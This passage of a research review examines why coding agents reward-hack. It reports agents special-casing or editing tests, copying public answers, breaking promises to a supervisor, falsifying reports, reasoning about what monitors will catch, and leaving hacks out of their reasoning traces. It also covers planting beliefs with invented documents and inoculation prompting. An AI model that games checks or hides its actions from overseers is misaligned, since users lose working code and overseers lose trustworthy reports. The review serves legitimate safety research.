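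This experiment is close to the one that would distinguish a misreading from a want in the shop agent's case. The prompt still tied acceptance to passing all the tests, so an agent willing to defy the developer to get accepted had the same reason to cheat as before. The result favors the view that these agents had been guessing at the developer's priorities. It isn't conclusive, because an agent that wanted acceptance would also stop cheating if it thought the new sentence changed the rule for acceptance, or if it always put clear instructions ahead of what it wanted.

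GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek recognized the conflict in their written reasoning in 95% of cases, so if they misunderstood anything, it was which of the two demands mattered more. They clearly disclosed the conflict in their final reports in only 27%. An agent that believed it had made the right choice would have had little reason to omit the conflict, although brief reports leave out a lot.

Wording had a similar effect in machine-learning tasks. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs that make predictions, such as which Titanic passengers survived. The workspace included a "public" set of test cases with their answers, and after each round a simulated user asked for a higher score on that set. A hidden "private" set showed whether the program had really improved. An agent could cheat by copying the public answers or training on them.

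In a comparison of prompt wordings, all 12 runs with the default prompt exploited the public answers. That prompt mentions that the answers are available and doesn't forbid using them. A reminder to treat them as test data, "rather than training or tuning data", reduced the number of runs that exploited them to nine. An explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or direct prediction reduced it to one.

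In one odd case, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the milder reminder, decided not to train on the answers, and copied them into its predictions instead. It got a perfect public score and a private score of 0.01. It may have thought that copying was allowed, but an agent trying to work out what the user meant would be unlikely to read the reminder as ruling out only training. The behavior looks more like pursuing the score while following the literal wording of the instructions.

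Zhong and colleagues also compared prompt wordings. In the loosest prompt, they told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests without modifying them. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test is flawed, and not to shape the code around the tests. The table lists their results, all on conflicting tests, alongside those of the other two experiments.

| Tasks and agents | Hacking with looser wording | Hacking with explicit wording |
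|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Puzzles, o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Real projects, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Real projects, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Machine-learning tasks, four agents together (12 runs per wording) | 100% | 8% |
| Small Python tasks, the five models that cheated | 65–100% | 0% |

Misreading accounts well for the rows where hacking nearly disappears, but much less well for the results on the real projects. With 349 tasks per wording, GPT-5's 12-point drop is more than three standard errors, so the wording probably had an effect, but more than half of its runs still ended in a hack. Opus 4.1's five-point drop could be chance.

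### Hacking after a clear prohibition

An agent that hacks under the strict prompt may not have noticed that the test was wrong. This is plausible in a large project, where the specification is a long bug report and the faulty line is one of hundreds. The error is easier to notice in the puzzles, where the same input appears in a short list of tests with two different expected values. o3 still hacked a third of the puzzles after reading that it should stop, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

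In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues let agents that found an error in the task submit the text "flag_for_human_intervention", which ended the run. On the conflicting version of the real projects, GPT-5's hacking rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option lowered their scores on the uncorrupted tasks only slightly, so they were not flagging every task. GPT-5 could apparently recognize most of the faulty tasks it would otherwise have hacked.

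The strict prompt had also told the agents to stop, but in that setup stopping didn't end the run, because the harness required a fixed number of turns. It also returned a list of failing tests after each failed submission. An agent might reasonably conclude that the developer wanted a pass after all. Averaged over all the models, this feedback raised hacking on the conflicting version from 33% with a single submission to 38%.

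GPT-5 and o3 usually took an honest exit when doing so ended the task, so they were not trying to pass the tests by any means. A desire to finish the job in some recognized way fits their behavior better than a desire to see the tests pass. The exit changed Opus 4.1's behavior much less, so an explanation that works for one model can fail for another on the same tasks.

The kind of hack is also evidence of the agent's goal. Gabor and colleagues object that in many of the *ImpossibleBench* cases, especially those from models other than OpenAI's, the model corrected a test that was actually wrong. That breaks an explicit rule, but a programmer who wanted a correct test file might do the same. One of GPT-5's hacks is harder to explain innocently. A test in Django, a toolkit for building websites, required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a new type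 of object that counts as equal to any string. This does nothing for the user and makes later comparisons meaningless, so its only apparent use is to make the test pass.

An agent that knowingly violates a prohibition it understands has not misread the request, but it may still be acting from habit. To rule out habit, researchers have to change what the agent believes it will gain from the violation, for instance by training it further.

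### Pressure, threats and an auditor

If agents hack because they want to satisfy a demanding user, they should hack more when the user pushes harder. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, 13 agents attempted each of 34 tasks three times, with up to 30 rounds per run. GPT-5.4 judged the code from suspicious rounds and agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 197 of 214 cases. Most of its errors were missed exploits. Chen and colleagues report 403 exploitative runs out of 1,326 in their results section but 462 in their conclusion. GPT-5.4 exploited the public answers in 97.1% of its own runs, while Llama 3.3 70B never did.

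All of these agents faced the same insistent user. To isolate the effect of pressure, the researchers varied the user's tone on three of the tasks with four of the agents:

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average first round with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.7 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.2 |
| Insistent | 9 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.2 |

The agents cheated sooner as the user became more insistent. This trend appeared to reverse when the user was abusive, but with 12 runs per row, the reversal could easily be chance. The trend fits a misreading of the request as well as it fits a desire for a high score. If a user complains after every round that the score is too low, an agent that is only trying to work out the request would also conclude that the score is what matters.

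Ozer and Nti tried a different kind of pressure, using prompts that described repeated failure in some runs and threatened the agent with shutdown in others. Neither had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither did a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. If the agents had been cheating only because they expected nobody to look, the notice should have reduced cheating considerably, except in the two Claude models, which never cheated.

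The researchers had also asked the models, in 700 written dilemmas, whether they would take a shortcut such as marking a failing test as skipped. When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut only once. GPT-5.6 never chose it, but cheated in 86% of its coding runs. Asking an agent about its intentions is evidently a poor way to predict its behavior. However, the dilemmas presented an honest option and a shortcut side by side, whereas in the coding tasks the agent had to notice for itself that special-casing one input was a shortcut.

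### Separating ability from inclination

An agent that doesn't hack may be unable to find a hack. Chen and colleagues found that agents with better private scores exploited the public answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. The stronger agents may have been more inclined to cheat or just better at it.

The research group EleutherAI separated these possibilities for two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a flawed checking program that the exploit can fool, and a secure checker shows whether the solution works. The group trained the models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

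When asked to, Qwen found as many exploits as GPT-OSS. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used roughly 70% of the exploits it could find, while Qwen used less than 15%. Qwen's low rate therefore can't be due to a lack of skill. Someone who knew only how capable the two models were would have predicted the same behavior from both.

An inclination isn't necessarily a desire. The training examples may have given both models a habit that spread more readily to new kinds of exploit in GPT-OSS. Because the researchers had trained both models to hack, neither rate applies to the models as released.

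Other experimenters could easily use the same method. Llama 3.3 70B's clean record would be more informative if the researchers had also asked it to raise the public score by any available means and it had succeeded. The clean records of the two recent Claude models are easier to interpret because special-casing one input takes a line or two of code, which is surely within their ability.

### Applying the results to ordinary work

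These experiments deliberately tempt agents to hack. Suppose that one task in 200 at the online shop has a test that contradicts the request. An agent that hacks 76% of such tasks would then hack only about 0.4% of all its tasks for this reason. To forecast the shop agent's behavior, the developer needs to know how often her own tests are wrong, and she can't learn that from a benchmark.

The agents may also have recognized that they were being tested. The model that Williams and colleagues used to sort transcripts classified nearly all of those from impossible coding tasks as tests. A prohibition could make recognition more likely. Few developers warn an agent against special-casing, so a model that reads such a warning may infer that its honesty is being tested. Part of the drop in hacking could then come from that inference, and the same warning might reduce hacking less in the shop's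 project. Recognition could also increase hacking if the model treats an obvious test as a puzzle in which only the score counts.

The rates also go out of date quickly. *ImpossibleBench* and *EVILGENIE* tested models from 2024 and 2025, and within that period Anthropic's newer models hacked less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The effect of a change in wording doesn't reliably carry over from one model or task to another. The strict prompt nearly ended GPT-5's hacking on puzzles but not o3's, and it did little to reduce GPT-5's hacking on real projects. A developer who wants to know if a line in the prompt will keep her agent from changing the 90 to 100 has to run the comparison on her own model, with tasks that resemble the shop's.

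## Experiments that change what the model believes or was trained on

Some researchers change an agent's beliefs through further training instead of the prompt, because a line added to the prompt can make the agent suspect a test. Others train several copies of a model to use the same hack, each under different instructions, and compare how the copies behave in other situations.

### Telling an obedient model from a reward-seeking one

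Suppose the shop agent had found the faulty file. It would have repaired the discount whether it wanted to do what the developer asked or wanted a high score, because the repair also makes the test pass. Further training on such tasks wouldn't distinguish between these motives, since both earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior only when the agent believes that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

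Højmark and colleagues, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, published the most direct test of this on coding models in July 2026. They needed choices with no correct answer, so they used three matters of Python style. A programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a for-loop, can put text in double or single quotes, and can catch errors or let the program stop. The researchers then gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about who prefers which style. If one copy believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other believes the reverse, the explanations predict different code:

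| What guides the model's style | Copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions | Copy that believes users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards | More comprehensions | Fewer comprehensions |
| What users want | Fewer comprehensions | More comprehensions |
| Habit | The usual number | The usual number |

### Planting a belief with invented documents

The researchers changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that state the belief. They first described a world in which the belief is true. A language model then extracted individual facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including style guides, news articles and academic papers. In one invented meeting transcript, a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling double quotes "a commitment". The researchers trained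 each copy of the model on two such collections of equal size, one for each side of the conflict. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, because a model that read about other AI systems changing their style might imitate them.

Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about four "authorities": the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on a coding model. As evidence that models do more than recite planted claims, they cite Slocum and colleagues, who found in 2025 that such claims persisted under hostile questioning and influenced models on related tasks.

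At first the researchers planted only one preference at a time. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU regulation that favors comprehensions. The model should have ignored the regulation, but it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Models with other loyalties made similar inferences, and the style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The researchers call this "belief transfer".

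Belief transfer would also confound a simple experiment on the shop agent. If the agent learned only that the grader rewards unchanged test files, it might conclude that the developer wants them unchanged too, so an obedient agent and a reward-seeking one would both stop editing them. Teaching the agent that the developer wants the opposite of what the grader rewards blocks this inference.

Let $R$ be the share of a model's solutions that have some feature $f$, such as comprehensions. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

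$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{other prefers not-}f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{other prefers } f).$$

A positive gap means that the model's style follows the grader, and a negative one that it follows the other authority. The logit, or log-odds, gives more weight to changes in features that are already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. This design changes a belief while keeping the task the same, as the formal tests of attribution require.

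### Models whose loyalty was known in advance

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models for which they already knew the right answer. They instructed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to serve one authority in tasks where several authorities disagreed. They kept the runs in which it did so and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority looked like its own aim. They then finetuned gpt-oss-120b on the edited runs to produce three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

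On short Python exercises, every gap favored the authority the model had learned to serve. For the model that had learned to serve the grader, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The model that had learned to serve users did less well, and in three other sets of tasks its average gap slightly favored the grader.

The researchers attribute this to weak training of that one model. When asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the grader's model named the grader 99% of the time. The original gpt-oss-120b had also leaned toward the grader, and the training moved the gap toward users on all four sets of tasks. This defense is reasonable, but it implies that a change in $\Delta$ between two versions of a model is more trustworthy than the sign of $\Delta$ for one version. The researchers also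 had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. For a new model, a gap near zero could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents were poor.

### Reward-seeking over the course of training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They finetuned 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

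Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest snapshots, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed little. If training had only made the model more responsive to whatever it had read, all the gaps should have grown.

The average conceals a good deal of variation. The researchers calculated the probability that each gap had really grown, given the number of samples:

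| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coding after a promise to a supervisor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Programming exercises done as an agent | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| All 14 sets together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent exercises most resemble the shop agent's work, but they provide some of the weakest evidence. The model may seek reward less on such tasks, or it may recall the invented documents less often while working with files and tools.

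A fixed habit can't explain the overall trend, because both copies of a snapshot began with the same habits. A subtler deflationary explanation is that training made a grader come to mind more easily. The snapshots' written reasoning rarely mentioned the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, but it did mention the grader's, and later snapshots generally did so more. Perhaps the late snapshot follows the grader's preferences simply because they come to mind while it is coding.

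The researchers tested part of this by keeping only samples whose reasoning correctly recalled the planted preferences. The gap in favor of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. However, this filter discarded nearly all of the early snapshot's samples on many tasks and left no usable comparison for the agent exercises. The researchers also suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, a control they haven't run. A style guide is at least as closely associated with code as a grader is, so if the late snapshot still favored the grader, that association would be a poor explanation for the result.

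### Keeping or breaking a promise

Because style is harmless, Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about honesty. One copy of the model was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. They tested the model on a programming task that requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, the agent must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

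| Snapshot | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late snapshot, the calculation is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} = 1.90 + 2.31 \approx 4.2.$$

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. Each percentage behind these odds comes from roughly 300 runs, so chance can't explain the difference between the early and late snapshots.

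Before it was given any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as the copy that broke it 87% of the time. A forecaster who knew only that earlier rate would have predicted a similar rate for the other copy and been wrong by nearly 80 points. Someone who thought the model wanted the grader's approval would have predicted a large drop, but not its exact size.

Obedience to OpenAI's leadership doesn't explain the result either. When the leadership wanted the task finished but the grader rewarded honesty, an obedient model should have broken more promises, yet the late snapshot kept 91% of them. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The planted beliefs had little effect on the early snapshot but a large effect on the late one.

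The absolute rates are less informative. After finetuning, both copies of the early snapshot broke far fewer promises than the original snapshot, even though one copy now believed that the grader rewards finishing. The researchers suspect that thousands of documents about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, whatever they said about the grader. The invented documents also describe situations much like the promise task, so the model probably recalled them more easily there than it would in ordinary work.

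### Models trained to tamper with tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 that it had trained to hack. Redwood had rewarded both models for code that passed unit tests, and they had learned to pass the tests by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so these models were a fairer test of the method than the ones the team had built itself.

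On the short Python exercises, swapping the preferences of the grader and another authority shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of comprehensions toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points for the version trained to hack. Training Kimi K2.5 to hack raised its shift from 2 points to 15. Redwood had the separate impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the hacking more deeply than Kimi had, which fits gpt-oss-120b's larger increase.

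The invented documents contain nothing about changing test files. If a model had learned only "when a test fails, edit it", that would not explain why it started writing comprehensions for a grader. These two models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders, perhaps in addition to the habit. This is evidence that a narrow habit alone doesn't explain their hacking, though other models might acquire one.

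The researchers also ran a suggestive check, giving the finetuned models coding tasks that included an impossible test. After the finetuning on invented documents, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of runs, no more often than the version without hacking training. But it passed the impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the version without hacking training, mostly by special-casing the input in its solution. The model had learned to tamper with test files but now got the same result another way, as one would expect if it was trying to pass the test. However, it could still have edited the file, and the finetuning may have disrupted one habit and left another intact.

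### Why stating the conflict in the prompt didn't work

It would take much less work to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one style and users another. Højmark and colleagues tried this. As a basic check, they instructed a model to serve one authority above all others, and its style followed that authority's stated preference. Without such an instruction, the models' style often did not follow the stated preferences unless the models were also prompted to think explicitly about each authority.

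With that request included, both the early and late snapshots of o3 favored the grader, but the early one often did so more strongly, contrary to the finetuning results. In five other tests that relied on prompts, the early snapshot appeared more reward-seeking in two, the late one in two, and they tied in the last.

GPT-5.5's results were even less stable. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, its style shifted toward the grader by 40 points in the comparison with users and by 19 points in the comparison with OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose behind the task, GPT-5.5 leaned slightly away from the grader in both comparisons, by 5 and 9 points.

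The researchers' main explanation for the prompt results is that a model that notices an artificial conflict starts reasoning about the evaluation's purpose, and the late snapshot did this more than the early one. The late snapshot was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in the prompt. These are plausible reasons to distrust the prompt results, but the researchers also distrust the results because they contradict an expectation that reward-seeking grows with training. The researchers concede that their other prompt-based signals would look much the same whether or not reward-seeking had grown, so the case for growth depends mostly on the finetuning experiments.

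Finetuning can also make a model suspicious if it realizes that its new beliefs are fabricated. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 samples for such doubts in writing and confirmed only one case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered if the grading information was "a red herring". Models can also have doubts they don't write down. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to fool.

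### Limits of the belief experiments

A model can learn a planted belief and still fail to use it. After training on the two opposing document collections, the model devoted to OpenAI's leadership correctly reported EU law's preferred style in only 27% of answers, compared with 100% when the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone. In many of the wrong answers, it either swapped the two preferences or recalled both and then gave the one that would please the leadership.

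Recall was also poor in some coding tasks. On the promise task, only about 1% of Kimi K2.5's samples mentioned the planted preferences about error handling, and its error handling hardly changed. A small gap can therefore come from poor recall as well as from indifference. This especially complicates the comparison between early and late o3, because the late snapshot mentioned the planted preferences more often.

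Differences between the document collections could also cause errors. If the documents about graders are more believable than those about users, the grader will seem more influential than it is. A constant difference can't explain why the gap grew over training, but a changing one could if the other documents had become less believable to the late snapshot relative to those about the grader. When the researchers asked both snapshots to rate the documents' realism, the late one gave slightly lower ratings to all four kinds. They consider this weak evidence, since a rating may not reflect how deeply a model absorbs a document in training.

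The researchers also didn't compare the finetuned models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they may have missed other changes caused by the finetuning. The evidence on training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short, so it's unclear how far the results extend to ordinary use.

Højmark and colleagues measured style and honesty, so their results don't predict what the shop agent will do. The same method would work if $f$ were an edit to the test. One copy of the agent would believe that the grader rewards any passing test while developers want the test files left alone, and the other copy would believe the reverse. A large positive gap would favor the explanation that the agent seeks the grader's approval. A gap near zero would favor habit, provided the agent demonstrably remembered both preferences while working.

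### Training the same hack under different instructions

The belief experiments test what guides a model that has finished training, while other experiments test what a model learns from being rewarded for hacking. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which showed that rewarding a model for unintended behavior can lead to "emergent misalignment", or bad behavior in situations unlike those in training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that models' scores on misalignment tests rose clearly around the time the models began to hack, with no such rise in models that never learned to hack.

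One explanation is that the effect of a reward depends on how the model interprets the act being rewarded. Suppose training rewards a model for changing the 90 in the shop's test to 100. If the model takes this to be cheating, the reward may strengthen a general willingness to cheat, or a persona that cheats, and the effects could appear even in tasks without tests. If the instructions had invited the model to change the tests, the same edit would have been obedient, and the reward would have strengthened only obedience. On this account, one sentence in the training prompt can change how the model behaves in other tasks.

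A simple habit account doesn't predict this. The edit and the reward are the same with or without the invitation, so the model should learn the same habit of editing tests, and there is no obvious reason for it to start lying about other things.

Developers can test the difference with inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to Misbehave at Train-Time Improves Test-Time Alignment*, found that this can reduce reward hacking, flattery and toxic language after finetuning, with limited harm to the skills the model was supposed to learn. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the added instructions presented hacking as aligned behavior. Models that learned to hack under these instructions scored very similarly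 on misalignment to models that had never hacked.

The wording therefore matters a great deal, as the account based on meaning predicts. But there are other ways to explain why it matters.

### Explaining inoculation without meaning

Wichers and colleagues found that the best inoculating instructions tend to be those that elicit the bad behavior before training. This suggests that the instruction leaves training with less to change. For example, a model might hack 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% when the prompt asks for hacks. Raising the rate to 99% would require a change in log-odds of 7.5 under the first prompt but only 2.4 under the second. A smaller change to the network may well have smaller effects elsewhere, regardless of how the model regards hacking.

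Another possibility is that the model learns the bad behavior in full but associates it with the instruction, so the behavior disappears when the instruction is removed. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 critique by Maxime Riché and a co-author, raises this problem. The association could form even if the model attached no moral significance to the act.

*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training Can Suppress Them at Test-Time* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for such an association. The researchers trained models to write insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment, but included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. Afterwards, the models behaved well with no instruction or with one telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the prompt "You are evil"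 easily brought the misalignment back.

That result fits either account, since a model that associates insecure code with playing a villain should misbehave when asked to play one. But the prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought back some misalignment. The second prompt asks for the opposite of what the model did in training and resembles the training situation mainly because it mentions writing code. An association with surface cues therefore explains its effect more naturally than the model's understanding of the instruction does.

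### Changing the belief without changing the prompt

If the meaning of the hack is what matters, researchers should be able to change the model's opinion of hacking directly, without the inoculating instruction. *Shallow Beliefs* describes an attempt to do this with synthetic document finetuning, using invented documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behavior. The researchers then questioned the model directly, checked whether the belief carried over to other topics, argued against the belief, and asked the model to judge hacks of the kind it was training on. On every measure, the model expressed the belief significantly more often than without the documents.

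Even so, the belief did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when it learned to hack, although a prompt instruction with much the same content had kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. This favors the deflationary accounts. An instruction is present whenever the model hacks during training, so it can serve as a cue and raise the rate of hacking from the start, while a background belief may do neither.

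Someone who prefers the explanation based on meaning can reply that the model never really held the belief. The paper's title calls such beliefs shallow, and all four checks measured what the model wrote about hacking. Under the interpretationist criterion, a belief has to help predict what a system does, which includes more than consistently expressing an opinion. But if a planted belief counts as real only when it has the predicted effect, no experiment of this kind could count against the explanation. The explanation's defenders would need to state in advance some other sign that the model held the belief, such as a change in how often it chooses to hack when it is free not to.

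The failure also raises a question about the experiments on o3, which used the same technique. The planted beliefs clearly did influence behavior in those experiments, since the late snapshot's promise-breaking depended on them. But a model can use the belief "The grader rewards honesty" to work out which action will succeed in the task at hand. The belief "Hacking is compatible with being aligned" would have to influence how repeated rewards reshape the network, possibly without the model ever thinking of it. A model could therefore easily use the first belief even if the second had no effect.

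Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional Misalignment* that common interventions can leave a model with emergent misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. If the shop agent's maker had used inoculation prompting, the agent might leave test files alone under the developer's usual prompt but tamper with them when a project file included a phrase from its training. The developer would learn more by running the agent on a few faulty tests with prompts that mention hacking, loopholes or permission to edit tests, and comparing the results with those from her usual prompt, than by asking it what it thinks of tampering, which can't rule this out.

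## Reasoning traces and the claim that an agent hid a hack

Most coding agents write about what they are doing before and between their actions. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Reading it seems much easier than running experiments to find out why an agent tampered with a test. Suppose the shop agent wrote "The test still expects 90. Let's make the test pass" just before it changed the 90 to 100.

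That line could be related to the edit in three ways. It may have helped cause the edit, in which case the agent would have been less likely to change the test if it had written something else. It may accurately report a process inside the network that would have produced the edit anyway. Or it may only tend to accompany such edits, because people often write such things before changing a test and the model learned from their text. A developer who only wants warning of an edit can use the line in all three cases. But if the line only accompanies the edit, it is a poor guide to what the agent would do if somebody locked the test file.

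### From passing tests to pleasing graders

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI monitored the traces of a frontier reasoning model during training, partly for signs that it was thinking about its own training, such as mentions of reward functions. The monitor flagged only a few hundred samples for this, and most were false alarms. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, noted that the model was clearly trying to pass tests but never wrote that it wanted to pass them to get a high reward. He also objected to the paper's comparison with Hanoi in 1902, where people began farming rats because the government paid for rat tails. He argued that those people already wanted money, whereas training changes a model in response to reward whether or not the model wants it.

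One reader agreed but replied that a handful of examples couldn't show that the models wanted reward "or anything else really". The reader asked for many more traces, from different models and settings, and for experiments that remove parts of the traces.

Other models' traces do mention reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied snapshots from the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues later used. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's stated scenario. On a task that could not be completed honestly, a late snapshot's trace included reasoning about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. On another task, its trace included reasoning about which answers would "maximize final reward".

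Metagaming differs from recognizing a test, because a model can reason about what a monitor might catch without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use. The model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. Metagaming also differs from reward-seeking, because a model can write at length about the grader and then do what the user asked, or take the grader into account without mentioning it.

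Metagaming became more common over the training run, in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one task the traces stayed about the same length while the share with metagaming rose. It is harder to rule out that the model had always considered such things and only began to write them down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) raises this as a general problem in comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Later o3 snapshots also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often for oversight outside the task's scenario, so a search for "reward" would have missed many of these references.

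### When the reasoning doesn't match the action

Højmark and colleagues cite the metagaming study when they warn that reasoning often "does not map cleanly onto the final action". In one of the study's tasks, the model must fill in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets, then give a copy to a safety board that may refuse them. The model can deceive the board by altering the copy. As training went on, snapshots of the model reasoned about more kinds of oversight and more theories of what the task rewarded, but the last snapshots took the dishonest action about as often as the first. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from individual traces why the model had taken it. A trace in which the model considers several graders, each favoring a different answer, will seem to explain whichever answer the model gives.

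In their own tests of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues also found that two o3 snapshots reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. The share is higher if some of the traces that mentioned the grader led to other actions.

A model may also come to mention the grader less in its traces, for good or bad reasons. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, the late snapshot metagamed in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. After further training, the released o3 metagamed in 2.7% and misbehaved in 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write about the grader, and they were still working on a way to tell which. On the impossible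 coding task, the released model metagamed nearly as often as the late snapshot (58.3% against 62.1%).

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning traces can make those traces less revealing, so a clean trace becomes weaker evidence that the agent did not hide a hack.

### Testing whether a stated reason matters

Researchers can test whether a trace causes an action by changing the trace and seeing whether the action changes. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this with a model that navigates from images. When the researchers inserted a trace that the model had not written for that scene, its decision followed the trace. But they point out that the model might only be copying words such as "turn right" without following the reasoning that led to them.

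The same doubt applies to the shop agent. If its trace contained "change 90 to 100", the agent would probably make that edit. This would show that the agent carries out the plans it writes, but not that it made this plan in order to pass the test. To learn about the motive, the developer has to vary the words "Let's make the test pass" and leave the agent free to choose a plan.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace can't show this, because the model could have written many different traces from the same starting point. They keep the beginning of a trace and have the model write the rest again, many times over. If $c$ is everything up to the sentence in question, $s$ is the sentence, and $s'$ stands for sentences with a different meaning that the model might have written instead, the effect of $s$ on the edit is

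$$P(\text{edit} \mid c, s) - P(\text{edit} \mid c, s').$$

Suppose the shop agent edits the test in 70 of 100 continuations after "Let's make the test pass". The developer then goes back to the point just before that line and collects 100 continuations in which the agent writes something else, such as "I should check the other files". If 66 of those also end in the edit, the line hardly mattered, even though it sounded like a reason. If only 15 do, the line was an important step.

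Macar and colleagues found that, in decision-making tasks, inserting text the model had not written had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, where the model writes the alternative itself. Removing a sentence can also make it seem less important than it is, because the model may write the same thing again two lines later. When a prompt contained a hint that affected the answer but never appeared in the reasoning, the hint shifted the reasoning gradually, so no single sentence contained the reason for the answer. The effect persisted even after the researchers removed the hint partway through.

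A trace may justify a choice that the model made for other reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's internal state whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the internal state toward the opposite choice, the model's behavior flipped in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. The researchers had caused that choice, so the stated justification can't have started it. Their experiment concerned ordinary tool calls, but a coding agent could justify an edit to a test in the same way.

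Traces are still useful. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models misbehaved covertly more when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. A trace that includes "this looks like a test" therefore often reveals something that affects what the model does next.

### Self-explanations as predictors

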